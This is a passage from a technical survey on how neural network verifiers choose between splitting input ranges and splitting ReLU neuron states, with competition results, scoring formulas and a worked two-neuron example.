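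Extra inputs may make neuron splitting harder as well. In another experiment, Bunel and colleagues started from a digit network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 hidden units, and varied one setting at a time, including the number of inputs from 5 to 784. More inputs made the problem harder, and the trend was similar for almost all programs. This is plausible because each additional input that varies can widen a neuron's pre-activation range and make the neuron unstable. However, the set has only 27 problems, and they advise caution in generalising from it.

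### How competition tools choose

PyRAT, developed mainly at the French research institute CEA-List, adopted the usual rule in stages. In 2023 it split inputs on smaller networks and relied on graphics processors and a local search for counterexamples on larger ones, according to its tool description in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). It entered eight benchmarks that year.

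*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that a year later PyRAT also split ReLUs on larger ReLU networks and entered every benchmark. Its developers described it as complete for ReLU networks, which they had not done in 2023. The new version had other improvements too, so neuron splitting may not be the only reason it could enter more benchmarks.

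*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains the change. Input splitting works well with few inputs but becomes inefficient as their number grows. A ReLU usually depends on several inputs, so splitting it divides the problem along several input dimensions at once. When PyRAT splits inputs, it estimates each input's importance from the width of its range and its relation to the output, much as α,β-CROWN does. It can also split the chosen input's range into more than two parts.

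PyRAT's developers still used this rule in 2026, but they gave no number for what counts as a "smaller" network or problem. The size of the network and the number of inputs can favor different kinds of split. The competition's lattice-shaped networks can be very large but have only two inputs, while a sentence classifier has 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Halving the range of each of those 30 inputs once would give more than a billion boxes.

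α,β-CROWN can split either inputs or neurons, and the tests of Clip-and-Verify used both. Li and colleagues use input splits for control problems, where the inputs are typically a few state variables and the function to be verified may combine several networks with a model of the physical system.

The α,β-CROWN team introduced Clip-and-Verify to the competition in 2025 for both kinds of split. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that the method more than halved the problem size and total running time when verifying Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system is stable. α,β-CROWN won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA.

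NeuralSAT runs on all benchmarks without parameter tuning, so it has to make any choice automatically. Its search uses techniques from programs that solve logical formulas, including learning from conflicts. CORA splits inputs and neurons in the same step. nnenum splits only by neuron state, and Agate splits only the input box.

### Counting only the inputs that vary

Any rule based on the number of inputs needs a sensible way to count them. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists an "effective input dimension" for each benchmark, but this figure can be much larger than the number of inputs that can vary under a given property.

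A verifier that chose the kind of split by counting the network's inputs would choose neuron splits for all of the following properties, even those with very few inputs to divide. One benchmark joins an image generator to a digit classifier and is listed as having 792 inputs. Each property fixes one image and varies only the numbers that control a distortion of it. Since the digit images have 784 pixels, this apparently leaves eight inputs to split. Another benchmark predicts the remaining lifetime of mechanical components in aircraft. Its networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but each robustness property varies only 2 to 16 of them. For the largest image network, the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528.

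Converting a problem to the competition's format can have the opposite effect. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an image classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly. A single number describes the movement, either a shift along one axis or a rotation about another. The benchmark replaces this number with a separate interval for each of 5,376 pixel values. The new property allows many images that no camera movement could produce, and a verifier can no longer divide the range of movement directly. Neurify avoided this problem for brightness changes by bisecting the brightness value itself.

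### Solved instances in 2026

The table shows how many instances six tools solved on 13 of the 2026 benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples. The first row gives the kind of split where the tool's developers specify it. A dash means the tool has no solved instances in the competition results for that benchmark. The input counts are the listed ones, so the caution about inputs that do not vary applies here too.

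| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kind of split* | | | | *inputs or neurons* | | *inputs if small, otherwise neurons* | | *both in one step* | *neurons* |
| Lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | 14 |
| Safety certificates | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
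| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 184 | 183 |
| Drone stability | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 897 | 841 |
| Encoded logic formulas | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 99 | 31 |
| Component lifetime | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 45 | 62 |
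| Small images, short time limit | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 151 | 140 | 22 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | – | – |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 52 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | – | – |
| Largest image network | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |

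α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in about two months with an AI coding assistant, and it combines several bounding methods with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT came third, NeuralSAT fourth and CORA sixth.

On the benchmarks in the table with at most 100 inputs, the leading tools leave few instances unsolved. Most of the remaining difficulty is in image classification. The tools differ in too many ways for these results to show that input splitting has solved the problems with few inputs. They compute bounds differently, search for counterexamples differently and run on different hardware. PyRAT, for example, ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026. Teams also supply their own parameters, and some adjust their methods for each benchmark. A fair test would run one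 tool twice and change only the kind of split.

The overall ranking is an even weaker guide to splitting because wrong answers carry a large penalty. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers, which reduced its score there to zero despite 963 correct answers. Without those penalties, it would have gained about 89 points and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

Even so, some comparisons are informative. Agate combines input splits with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common bounding methods, while SuperSimple uses much tighter linear bounds and never splits. A late bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid, so the table includes only proofs.

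| Benchmark | Inputs | Most proofs by any tool | Agate: loose bounds, input splits | SuperSimple: tighter bounds, no splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| Small images, short time limit | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

With five inputs, Agate's splits more than made up for its loose bounds. With 30 inputs the two tools performed almost equally, and with hundreds or thousands Agate proved nothing. This pattern agrees with the usual rule, except on the aircraft taxiing networks, where Agate proved nothing despite having only four inputs to split. These networks have about 16 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and interval arithmetic tends to lose accuracy with every layer. A larger C can outweigh a small d in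 the criterion d · log2(CW/m) < U.

The results for nnenum show that neuron splits can also succeed when a network has few inputs. It proved all 139 true ACAS Xu properties, as many as the three tools that solved the whole benchmark. On the first 45 instances, all true properties, nnenum took between 1.0 and 77.5 seconds each, while PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8. PyRAT probably split inputs here, given its stated rule, but it also had a graphics processor, which nnenum did not use. On the lattice networks, which have two inputs, nnenum proved only 3 of the 20 true properties, while CORA, which splits both inputs and neurons, proved 19. These networks can have tens of millions of parameters, so the cause may be the time nnenum needs for each subproblem rather than its choice of split.

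The gap between tools was largest on the smallest networks in the table, those in the drone stability benchmark. They have six inputs and 275 parameters, and the average time limit was about 27 seconds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties. PyRAT proved none of them, though it found 8 of the 12 counterexamples. By its developers' rule, PyRAT should split inputs on such a small problem. α,β-CROWN probably did so too, since Li and colleagues recommend input splits for this type of control problem. If so, the two tools got these different results with the same kind of split.

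## Comparing an input split with a neuron split at every step

At each step, a verifier can score every input and every unstable neuron in the current subproblem and make the split with the highest score, provided the scores are comparable. An obvious shared unit is the bound gain, which is how much a split raises the proven lower bound on f. Measuring it exactly would require making every possible split and bounding both parts, so most verifiers estimate it.

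### Two scores from one fast bound

Bunel and colleagues derived a score for inputs and a score for neurons from the same formula, a fast lower bound that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. One backward pass computes it. Let λ_j be the coefficient of neuron j's output in the expression for f when the pass reaches that neuron. For an unstable neuron, let s_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j) be the slope of the upper line and E_j = −l_j u_j/(u_j − l_j) its largest error. The lower line is the parallel one that Neurify uses, and the pass chooses between the two lines as in α,β-CROWN. For stable neurons E_j is zero, and s_j is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The bound is

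L = c + Σ λ_j s_j b_j + Σ min(a_i l_i, a_i u_i) − Σ max(−λ_j, 0) E_j,

where c is the offset of the last layer, b_j is the offset of neuron j, and a_i is the coefficient of input i at the end of the pass. The middle sum runs over the inputs and the other two over the neurons.

In the two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), both neurons have λ = −1, s = 1/2, E = 1 and b = 0. The input coefficients cancel, so the triangle relaxation gives the bound L = 1 + m − 2 = m − 1.

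BaBSB, the program that splits inputs, applies this formula to both halves of every possible cut. It then picks the input i with the largest value of

min(L on the lower half of i, L on the upper half of i).

The minimum is used because the property is proved only when it is proved on both halves. Testing every input takes 2d bound computations per step for a network with d inputs, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. In the two-ReLU network, splitting either input gives a bound of m − 2/3 on both halves, a gain of 1/3.

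The same procedure for neurons would need up to two backward passes for each unstable neuron, or 600 for an ACAS Xu network in which all 300 are unstable. BaBSR, the program that splits neurons, avoids this by counting only the two terms of L that contain the neuron's own offset and error. If the neuron becomes inactive, its offset term changes from λ_j s_j b_j to 0. If it becomes active, the term changes to λ_j b_j. The error term disappears in both cases. The score is therefore

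| min(−s_j λ_j b_j, (1 − s_j) λ_j b_j) + max(−λ_j, 0) E_j |.

A single backward pass supplies every λ_j, so it scores all the neurons at once.

The score leaves out the effect of fixing a neuron on earlier layers, where it changes the coefficients that the backward pass carries towards the inputs and therefore the other terms of L. Bunel and colleagues justify the omission by observing that the neuron's own terms generally dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. They also found the score unreliable when all its values are close to zero, and recommend then switching to another rule, such as a random choice that favours certain layers.

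In the two-ReLU network, the omitted terms cancel the whole benefit of a split. Each neuron scores 1 because splitting it removes an error of 1. But once the first neuron is inactive, the input coefficients change from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), which lowers the minimum of the input term over the box from 0 to −1.

Both scores have the same unit as f, so a verifier could rank them in one list, although BaBSB ranks only input splits and BaBSR only neuron splits. In the example, however, that list would put the neurons first, with a score of 1 against 1/3 for the input cut, even though the input cut has the larger immediate gain. This can happen because BaBSB bounds f on the actual halves, while BaBSR uses a shortcut that can greatly overestimate the gain.

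### CORA's rule and the size of the output set

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, apply one formula to both kinds of split. Their verifier, CORA, represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g_1, …, g_q, called generators, and contains every point

c + β_1 g_1 + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1.

A box is a zonotope with one generator per input. Each generator points along its input's axis, and its length is the input's radius r, which is half the width of the input's range. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the generators by its weight matrix. At an unstable ReLU, CORA replaces the function with a straight line plus an error interval of radius e, and adds a new generator to represent the interval.

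The result is a zonotope Y that contains every possible output. CORA measures its size by the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in all generators:

‖Y‖_F = √(Σ G_ij²).

The two scores are

- for an input with radius r: r · ∂‖Y‖_F/∂r
- for a ReLU with approximation error e: e · ∂‖Y‖_F/∂e

Each score multiplies a source of uncertainty by the rate at which the output set grows with it. CORA halves an input's range if that input has the highest score, and splits a neuron at zero if the neuron does. The competition version of CORA splits both an input and a neuron in the same step.

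On the two-ReLU network, each ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so e = 1/2. The input generators cancel at the output, which leaves two error generators of size 1/2 and an F-radius of √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71. Each neuron scores 0.35. If the derivative for an input includes the effect of r on the ReLU errors, each input also scores 0.35, so all four candidates tie.

The two splits have quite different actual effects. Cutting x1 reduces the F-radius to 0.5 in both halves, whereas splitting a neuron raises it to 0.87 if the input box stays the same, because the input generators no longer cancel. A derivative describes only small changes, not the removal of an entire error. The formula also slightly favours inputs in principle, because an input split only halves r while a neuron split removes all of e. A first-order estimate of the input split's benefit is therefore half its score.

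A smaller output set does not always give a better lower bound, either. In the earlier variant of f with the extra term 3(x3 + 1), x3 adds a generator of size 3 and scores 2.92, compared with 0.08 for each neuron. CORA would therefore split x3 first, as ReluVal's gradient rule would, but this would not raise the lower of the two resulting bounds. CORA partly compensates by trimming each part to the inputs that might violate the property, which at m = 0.6 leaves only inputs with x3 below about −0.87.

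Koller and colleagues compared the rule with a score based on the network's local gradient. For an input, the local score is r times the length of the derivative of the network's output at the centre of the box. For a neuron, e replaces r. The local score measures how strongly the output responds near one point, but not how loose the enclosure is. The second benchmark in the table, safeNLP, consists of the sentence classifiers with 30 inputs.

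| Benchmark | Score | Solved | Mean subproblems | Most subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | local gradient | 183 of 186 | 8,580.5 | 430,403 | 1.8 s |
| ACAS Xu | F-radius | 185 of 186 | 620.3 | 36,134 | 0.8 s |
| safeNLP | local gradient | 944 of 1,080 | 6,334.1 | 177,123 | 0.4 s |
| safeNLP | F-radius | 963 of 1,080 | 1,478.1 | 138,367 | 0.3 s |

On ACAS Xu, using the F-radius score cut the number of subproblems by a factor of about 14 but only roughly halved the mean time. CORA bounds up to 1,024 subproblems in one batch on a GPU, so removing some from a batch saves little time.

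The experiment is good evidence for measuring the enclosure rather than the network's gradient. It does not show whether mixing the two kinds of split helps, because both versions could split either inputs or neurons. Koller and colleagues did not run CORA with only input splits or only neuron splits, and they do not report how often it used each kind.

### When the best next split is the wrong one

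Even if a verifier could measure every bound gain exactly, always choosing the split with the largest gain could lead to a poor proof, as the two-ReLU network shows.

On the full box, the lower bound is m − 1 at every input. At the corner (1, 1), the first neuron's pre-activation is 2, the upper end of its range, where the upper line meets the ReLU. All the error at this corner therefore comes from the second neuron, and splitting the first cannot raise the bound there. At (1, −1), all the error comes from the first neuron, so splitting the second cannot raise the bound. Splitting either neuron alone therefore leaves the old bound at one corner and gains nothing, while splitting x1 gains 1/3.

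The same thing happens at every later step. After k cuts of x1, the part next to the edge x1 = 1 is a strip of width w = 2^(1−k), in which x2 still runs from −1 to 1. Both pre-activations range from −w to 2, and the lower bound is

m − 2w/(2 + w) = m − 2/(2^k + 1).

Splitting the first neuron again gains nothing, because its upper line is still exact at (1, 1), and the second neuron's is still exact at (1, −1). Cutting x2 would give m − w/(1 + w), which is lower than the m − 2w/(4 + w) from cutting x1 again. A verifier that always makes the split with the largest gain, and chooses x1 in the initial tie with x2, therefore keeps cutting x1 on this branch.

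| Splits on each branch | Lowest bound, following the largest gain | Lowest bound, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m − 1 | m − 1 |
| 1 | m − 2/3 | m − 1 |
| 2 | m − 2/5 | m |
| 3 | m − 2/9 | m |
| 10 | m − 2/1,025 | m |

For the property f ≥ 0 with m = 0, the search never finishes, although two neuron splits on each branch would prove it. Better estimates of the gain would not help, because the gains here are exact. Bunel and colleagues mention replacing the minimum of the two bounds with their maximum or product, but this would not change the first choice either, since both parts of a neuron split have the bound m − 1.

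Choosing the split with the largest gain is sometimes right. At m = 0.7, the first cut of x1 proves the property with two leaves, while neuron splitting needs four. The better choice depends on how much more the bound has to rise, which a rule that only compares gains does not account for.

Looking two splits ahead would reveal the neuron proof, but the number of split combinations grows quickly. An ACAS Xu network with all its neurons unstable has 305 candidates for the first split and about 93,000 ordered pairs. Even looking one split ahead takes enough computation that verifiers restrict it. Filtered smart branching (FSB), a rule for neurons only, simulates splits and measures the resulting bounds. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares FSB with BaBSR's estimate and with the paper's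 own rule, DRG-BaB, inside α,β-CROWN. The first three networks in the table classify photographs and the last classifies digits.

| Network | BaBSR: mean splits, time | DRG-BaB: mean splits, time | FSB: mean splits, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699, 9.8 s | 8, 7.1 s | 6, 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533, 25.2 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 19,768, 19.6 s |
| Base | 63,474, 40.7 s | 48,757, 29.4 s | 34,936, 26.1 s |
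| Digits | 911, 8.5 s | 996, 9.6 s | 651, 8.4 s |

FSB needed the fewest splits on all four networks, so a measured gain is a better guide than BaBSR's estimate, even though FSB measures only one step ahead. FSB was also the fastest on three of the networks. On the deep network, its simulations took more time than the saved splits would have. The means depend heavily on a few hard problems. On the wide network, the median was only three to five splits for every rule.

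DRG-BaB instead splits the neuron that contributes most to the error at the input where the current bound is lowest. It measures this contribution by multiplying the size of the neuron's coefficient by the height of the upper line above the ReLU at that input. When an input coefficient is zero, the rule uses that input's lower limit. Both coefficients are zero in the two-ReLU network, so the rule uses the point (−1, −1). The first neuron has no error there and the second has an error of 1, so DRG-BaB splits the second neuron, although the gain is zero. It then splits the first neuron, which completes the proof. The rule has no counterpart for inputs, because an input has no relaxation error of its own.

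### Counting the effect on later neurons

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, extend the idea of adding up errors so that it covers inputs too. Like VeryDiff, their verifier carries linear expressions and separate ReLU errors forward through the network, so it knows how much every neuron's error contributes to every later neuron and to the output. They distinguish three effects of a neuron split:

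- The direct effect is that the neuron's own error disappears from the output bound.
- The indirect effect is that later neurons get narrower ranges, and therefore smaller errors.
- The propagation effect is that the neuron now passes on an exact expression instead of its lower line.

The score leaves out the propagation effect, which Henriksen and Lomuscio found to be insignificant in ReLU networks. The effect can still matter for an individual step, as in the two-ReLU network, where it eliminates the gain from the first neuron split.

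The score of neuron n is

score(n) = direct(n) + Σ α(n, k) · score(k),

where the sum runs over all neurons k in later layers. Here α(n, k) estimates the fraction of neuron k's error that the split removes. If the error from n raises the upper limit of neuron k by ε, then α is ε/u_k, since neuron k would become inactive if its upper limit fell all the way to zero. If the error lowers the lower limit by ε, α is ε/|l_k|. The verifier starts with the last hidden layer, where only the direct effect exists, and works backwards.

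An input has no error, so its direct score is zero. Its indirect score uses the share of each neuron's range that a cut removes:

α(i, k) = |c_ik| Δ_i / (2(u_k − l_k)),

where Δ_i is the width of input i and c_ik is its coefficient in the expression for neuron k. Inputs and neurons thus receive scores in the same unit, the estimated reduction of relaxation error at the output.

The input x3 from the earlier example scores zero under this rule, which is appropriate for a proof because splitting x3 does not raise the lower of the two bounds. It had by far the highest score under CORA's rule.

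With Neurify's parallel lines, both neurons in the two-ReLU network have a direct score of 1. An input cut removes a quarter of each neuron's range, so each input scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. DEEPSPLIT would split one neuron first and then the other, which would still score 1 while each input scored only 1/4. These splits give the four-leaf proof, which choosing the largest one-step gain misses. The ranking finds this proof because it counts error removed anywhere in the box, even if the lowest bound does not rise immediately. At m = 0.7, the same ranking would miss the two-leaf input proof.

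To guarantee that the search finishes, DEEPSPLIT considers inputs only down to a fixed depth d in the tree.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the score on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With all techniques enabled, the verifier solved 75 cases in 31.6 seconds, using 8,643 branches on average. Without the indirect score, it solved the same number but took 429.9 seconds and used 174,040 branches, about 20 times as many.

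This experiment comes close to testing mixed splitting against pure neuron splitting. Under the paper's formulas, every input scores zero without the indirect score, so the second version has no basis for choosing an input to split. But removing the indirect score also changes the order of the neurons in the first hidden layer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The neuron order is the more likely cause of the difference, because the classifier has 784 input pixels and a single pixel rarely affects many neurons strongly. All the other networks in the study also classify images, so the results provide little evidence of how well the shared scale works when a network has few inputs.

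Later work has not always kept DEEPSPLIT's input splitting. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* adopts DEEPSPLIT's strategy for selecting ReLUs, and its own contribution is mainly the order in which it explores the subproblems.

### Joint and learned rules in 2025 and 2026

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) ranks input splits and neuron splits together. Its method computes which inputs lead a network to a given target region. The network's activation functions are polynomials, so restricting a neuron to a shorter interval reduces its relaxation error but does not generally make it linear. For each subproblem, the method computes linear lower and upper bounds on every output quantity in the definition of the target. It then breaks down the gap between the two bounds by source, scores every input and neuron by how much splitting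 it is expected to reduce the gap, and splits the one with the highest score.

BernBRS cuts the box in two if an input scores highest, but splits several neurons at once if neurons score highest. It samples inputs to find the mean and standard deviation of each selected neuron's values, and uses them to define a narrow central interval for that neuron. Dividing the range of each of p neurons into low, central and high parts would normally produce 3^p combinations. BernBRS instead divides the second neuron's range only where the first neuron is in its central interval, and so on. This gives at most 2p + 1 parts, or 9 instead of 81 for four neurons.

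Joint splits make the comparison harder to interpret. Splitting four neurons together may reduce the gap more than one input cut, but it can leave nine subproblems to bound rather than two. Three levels of input cuts would produce eight, so the joint split is fairly compared with about three levels of input cuts.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which verifies a physical system together with the neural network that controls it, over a series of time steps. CLIPPER can split the controller's neurons and, in the same search, a coordinate of the system's state at any time step. At the first step, splitting a coordinate is an ordinary input split. At a later step, the state depends on the controller's earlier decisions, so the split constrains an intermediate value, much as a neuron split does. It also tightens the bounds on every part of the system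 model that uses that coordinate.

Most other new rules still rank neurons only. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts FSB's scores according to how well each split agrees with the neuron states at the best solution found so far. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning, which is training through rewards and penalties, to produce a policy that selects an unfixed ReLU and the state to explore first. The policy's inputs include BaBSR's score, the neuron's bounds and the current depth of the tree.

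The penalty is designed to look further ahead than the next bound. If k neurons are unfixed before a split, the penalty is

(number of splits in the resulting subtree) / (2^k − 1),

and the program assigns it only once the search of that subtree is complete. A split with no immediate gain can therefore still receive a small penalty if it leads to a short proof. On the ACAS Xu networks, the learned policy reduced the average verification time by between 5.88% and 56.20% compared with the fixed rules in the same verifier.

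These networks have only five inputs, so adding input splits would slightly increase the number of candidates. However, the penalty would need a new definition because its denominator is the largest subtree that neuron splits can produce, and input splits can produce subtrees of unlimited size.

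## Dividing the input first and searching neuron states inside each box

A verifier can avoid comparing input splits with neuron splits by doing them in separate stages. An outer loop cuts the input region into boxes, and an inner solver decides whether the property holds in each box by searching the states of the ReLUs that are still unstable there. Because the inner solver is complete, the outer loop only has to make the neuron search easier, and the boxes need not be so small that a single bound proves the property.

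The main design question is when to stop dividing the input. The verifier Venus predicts from the number of stable neurons whether another division will help. Marabou tries to solve a box first and divides it only if time runs out.

### Venus: cutting until enough neurons are stable

Venus measures the difficulty of a box by its stability ratio, the share of the network's neurons that are stable on it. For each input, Venus halves the box along that input and averages the stability ratios of the two halves. It then cuts the box along the input with the highest average (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*).

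Venus then checks whether the cut is worth making. A box p at depth d, with the original problem P at depth 1, has the score

score(p, d) = (r(p) − r(P)) / d^(1/k),

where r is the stability ratio and k is a parameter. Venus makes the cut only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the score of the box. The original problem scores zero, so any rise in the average ratio justifies the first cut. Between depths 2 and 3, the gain over the original problem must grow by about 11% if k = 4, but only by 2% if k = 20. Cutting also stops once the stability ratio passes a fixed threshold. Botoeva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and k = 20 for the ACAS Xu networks, and 0.4 and k = 4 for image classifiers. On ACAS Xu, 0.7 corresponds to 210 stable ReLUs out of 300, but the score can end the cutting before a box reaches that number.

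In the two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), cutting the box once at a midpoint does not stabilise either neuron. The score stays at zero, so Venus would pass the whole box to the inner solver, which checks at most four combinations of neuron states whatever the margin. This avoids the long input search that a small margin would cause, but the rule does not detect that two successive cuts stabilise one neuron in every quarter of the box.

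The inner solver is a general program for mixed-integer linear problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers. As in MIPplanet, it splits neurons by branching on a variable δ for each unstable ReLU, which is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active.

Venus helps this search by looking for dependencies, which are pairs of neurons where one neuron's state forces the other's. In the two-ReLU network, consider the strip where x1 runs from 1/2 to 1. Both neurons are unstable there, but their pre-activations add up to 2x1, which is at least 1, so they cannot both be inactive. Venus would express this as the inequality

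δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1,

which it calls a dependency cut. The inequality removes one of the four combinations. In general, each dependency rules out a quarter of all combinations of states.

Venus looks for dependencies during the solver's search, when the states already fixed make new dependencies more likely. The analysis takes time, and Botoeva and colleagues got the best results by running it at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

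With its dependency analysis turned off, Venus solved 170 of the 172 ACAS Xu problems. NSVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming without splitting the input, solved six within a 24-hour limit for the whole set. This suggests that input splitting helped a lot, though NSVerify may not have got to most of the problems before time ran out, and the two programs differ in other ways.

Botoeva and colleagues isolated the effect of the cuts better in a test on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,024 ReLUs, where they switched individual techniques on and off. On the images that every version solved, adding input cuts to the basic solver raised the mean time from 38.2 to 42.6 seconds, while adding dependency cuts instead lowered it to 25.8 seconds. Input cuts reduced the total time over all 100 images from 13,555 to 11,410 seconds, but the solver finished 98 images either way. When the solver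 already had a tighter encoding of the ReLUs, input cuts increased the total from 6,778 to 8,278 seconds.

### Split-and-Conquer: cutting when time runs out

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe Marabou's outer loop, called Split-and-Conquer. It works as follows:

1. Divide the problem into one part for each available processor and put the parts in a queue with a time limit T.
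2. Give each idle worker a part from the queue and run the inner solver on it.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, stop. If it proves the property on the part, discard the part.
4. If the time runs out, divide the part into four and return them to the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.
5. When the queue is empty and all workers have finished, the property holds.

The loop always finishes because the inner solver needs only a finite time for any part, and the growing time limit eventually exceeds that time.

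Wu and colleagues prove that when the property is true, only a minority of calls time out without an answer. Suppose t calls time out and each produces N new parts. The tree then has at least Nt + 1 nodes, so fewer than 1/N of the calls time out, or fewer than a quarter when N = 4. This limits how many calls are wasted, but not how much time they take. If a call times out after 100 seconds and each of its four parts then takes 10 seconds, only one call in five has timed out, but it has used 71% of the total time.

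The outer loop can divide either the input box or the states of a neuron. Marabou's rule for choosing a neuron is meant to divide the work evenly. Two parallel workers finish only when the slower half is done, so halves that take 150 and 160 seconds finish sooner than halves that take 10 and 300. The choice is limited to the first 5% of unstable neurons, since early neurons affect more of the network, and the rule picks one whose pre-activation range is nearly symmetric about zero.

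### The two partitions compared

Wu and colleagues ran Marabou with two kinds of outer division, one splitting the input and the other splitting neurons. The inner solver split neurons in both versions, so this is much closer to a controlled test of the two kinds of split than the competition results are. Both versions ran on eight processor cores with a limit of one hour per problem. The table also includes Marabou without any outer division, running on one core. Each entry gives the number of proofs plus the number of counterexamples.

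| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | No outer division, one core | Input division, eight cores | Neuron division, eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 101 + 40 | 130 + 45 | 125 + 45 |
| Taxiway images | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 141 + 34 | 110 + 34 | 147 + 34 |
| Digit images | 784 | 300 | 140 + 11 | 78 + 19 | 181 + 22 |

With five inputs, the two divisions performed almost equally. The five extra proofs from input division all came from the first ACAS Xu property. With hundreds of inputs, dividing the box was worse than not dividing it, even with eight times as many cores. Dividing helped find counterexamples on the digit images, because searching in several places at once can reach one sooner, but the number of proofs fell from 140 to 78.

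This can happen because the time limits grow. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 seconds, the first limit is 20 seconds, and cutting a pixel leaves every part as hard as before. The limit passes 1,000 seconds only after ten rounds of division, and by then eight initial boxes have become more than eight million. Neuron division also restarts the solver after every timeout, but dividing a part into four fixes two more ReLUs in each new part.

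Wu and colleagues also ran Neurify on these problems. They state that it repeatedly partitions the input region on ACAS Xu and uses external solvers for individual neurons only on other networks. This is more explicit than the other accounts and makes it likely that Neurify's ACAS Xu times came from input splits. Neurify proved 133 of the ACAS Xu properties in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou with input division took 48,954 seconds to prove 130. When a problem has few inputs, computing fast bounds on many boxes can therefore work better than searching neuron states thoroughly on fewer boxes. However, Marabou found more counterexamples, 45 to Neurify's 39.

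A later version of Venus, Venus2, replaced the input cuts with neuron splits. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, split the neuron whose two states fix the states of the most other neurons, and pass the parts to a mixed-integer solver after a few levels. Venus2 solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 11.3 seconds on average, while the original Venus solved 184 and averaged 123.3 seconds. Venus2 also solved all 25 of the hardest digit problems, while the original solved three. It still solved 18 when it chose neurons at random, so most of this gain did not depend on choosing them carefully. Unlike the original, Venus2 first tries the whole problem and starts splitting only if the solver's search grows large.

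Input splitting remains useful for spreading work over many machines. Wu and colleagues ran five hard ACAS Xu problems on up to 1,000 cloud workers, and running time fell steadily up to more than 100 workers. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still supports both input and neuron splitting, but by default it splits inputs only when the network has at most ten. It can also give every worker the whole problem with a different random seed, since the random choices may lead one of them to an answer sooner.

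### Passing conflicts from a box to its parts

The main drawback of the two-stage design is repeated work. When the inner solver times out, it may already have ruled out many combinations of ReLU states. If the outer loop then splits the box and starts again, the solver may have to rule out the same combinations in both halves.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this repetition by saving the conflicts that the solver finds. A conflict is a set of ReLU states that no counterexample in the box can have. Either no input in the box produces those states together, or the property holds on every input that does. Venus's dependencies are two-neuron conflicts that follow from the network and the box alone.

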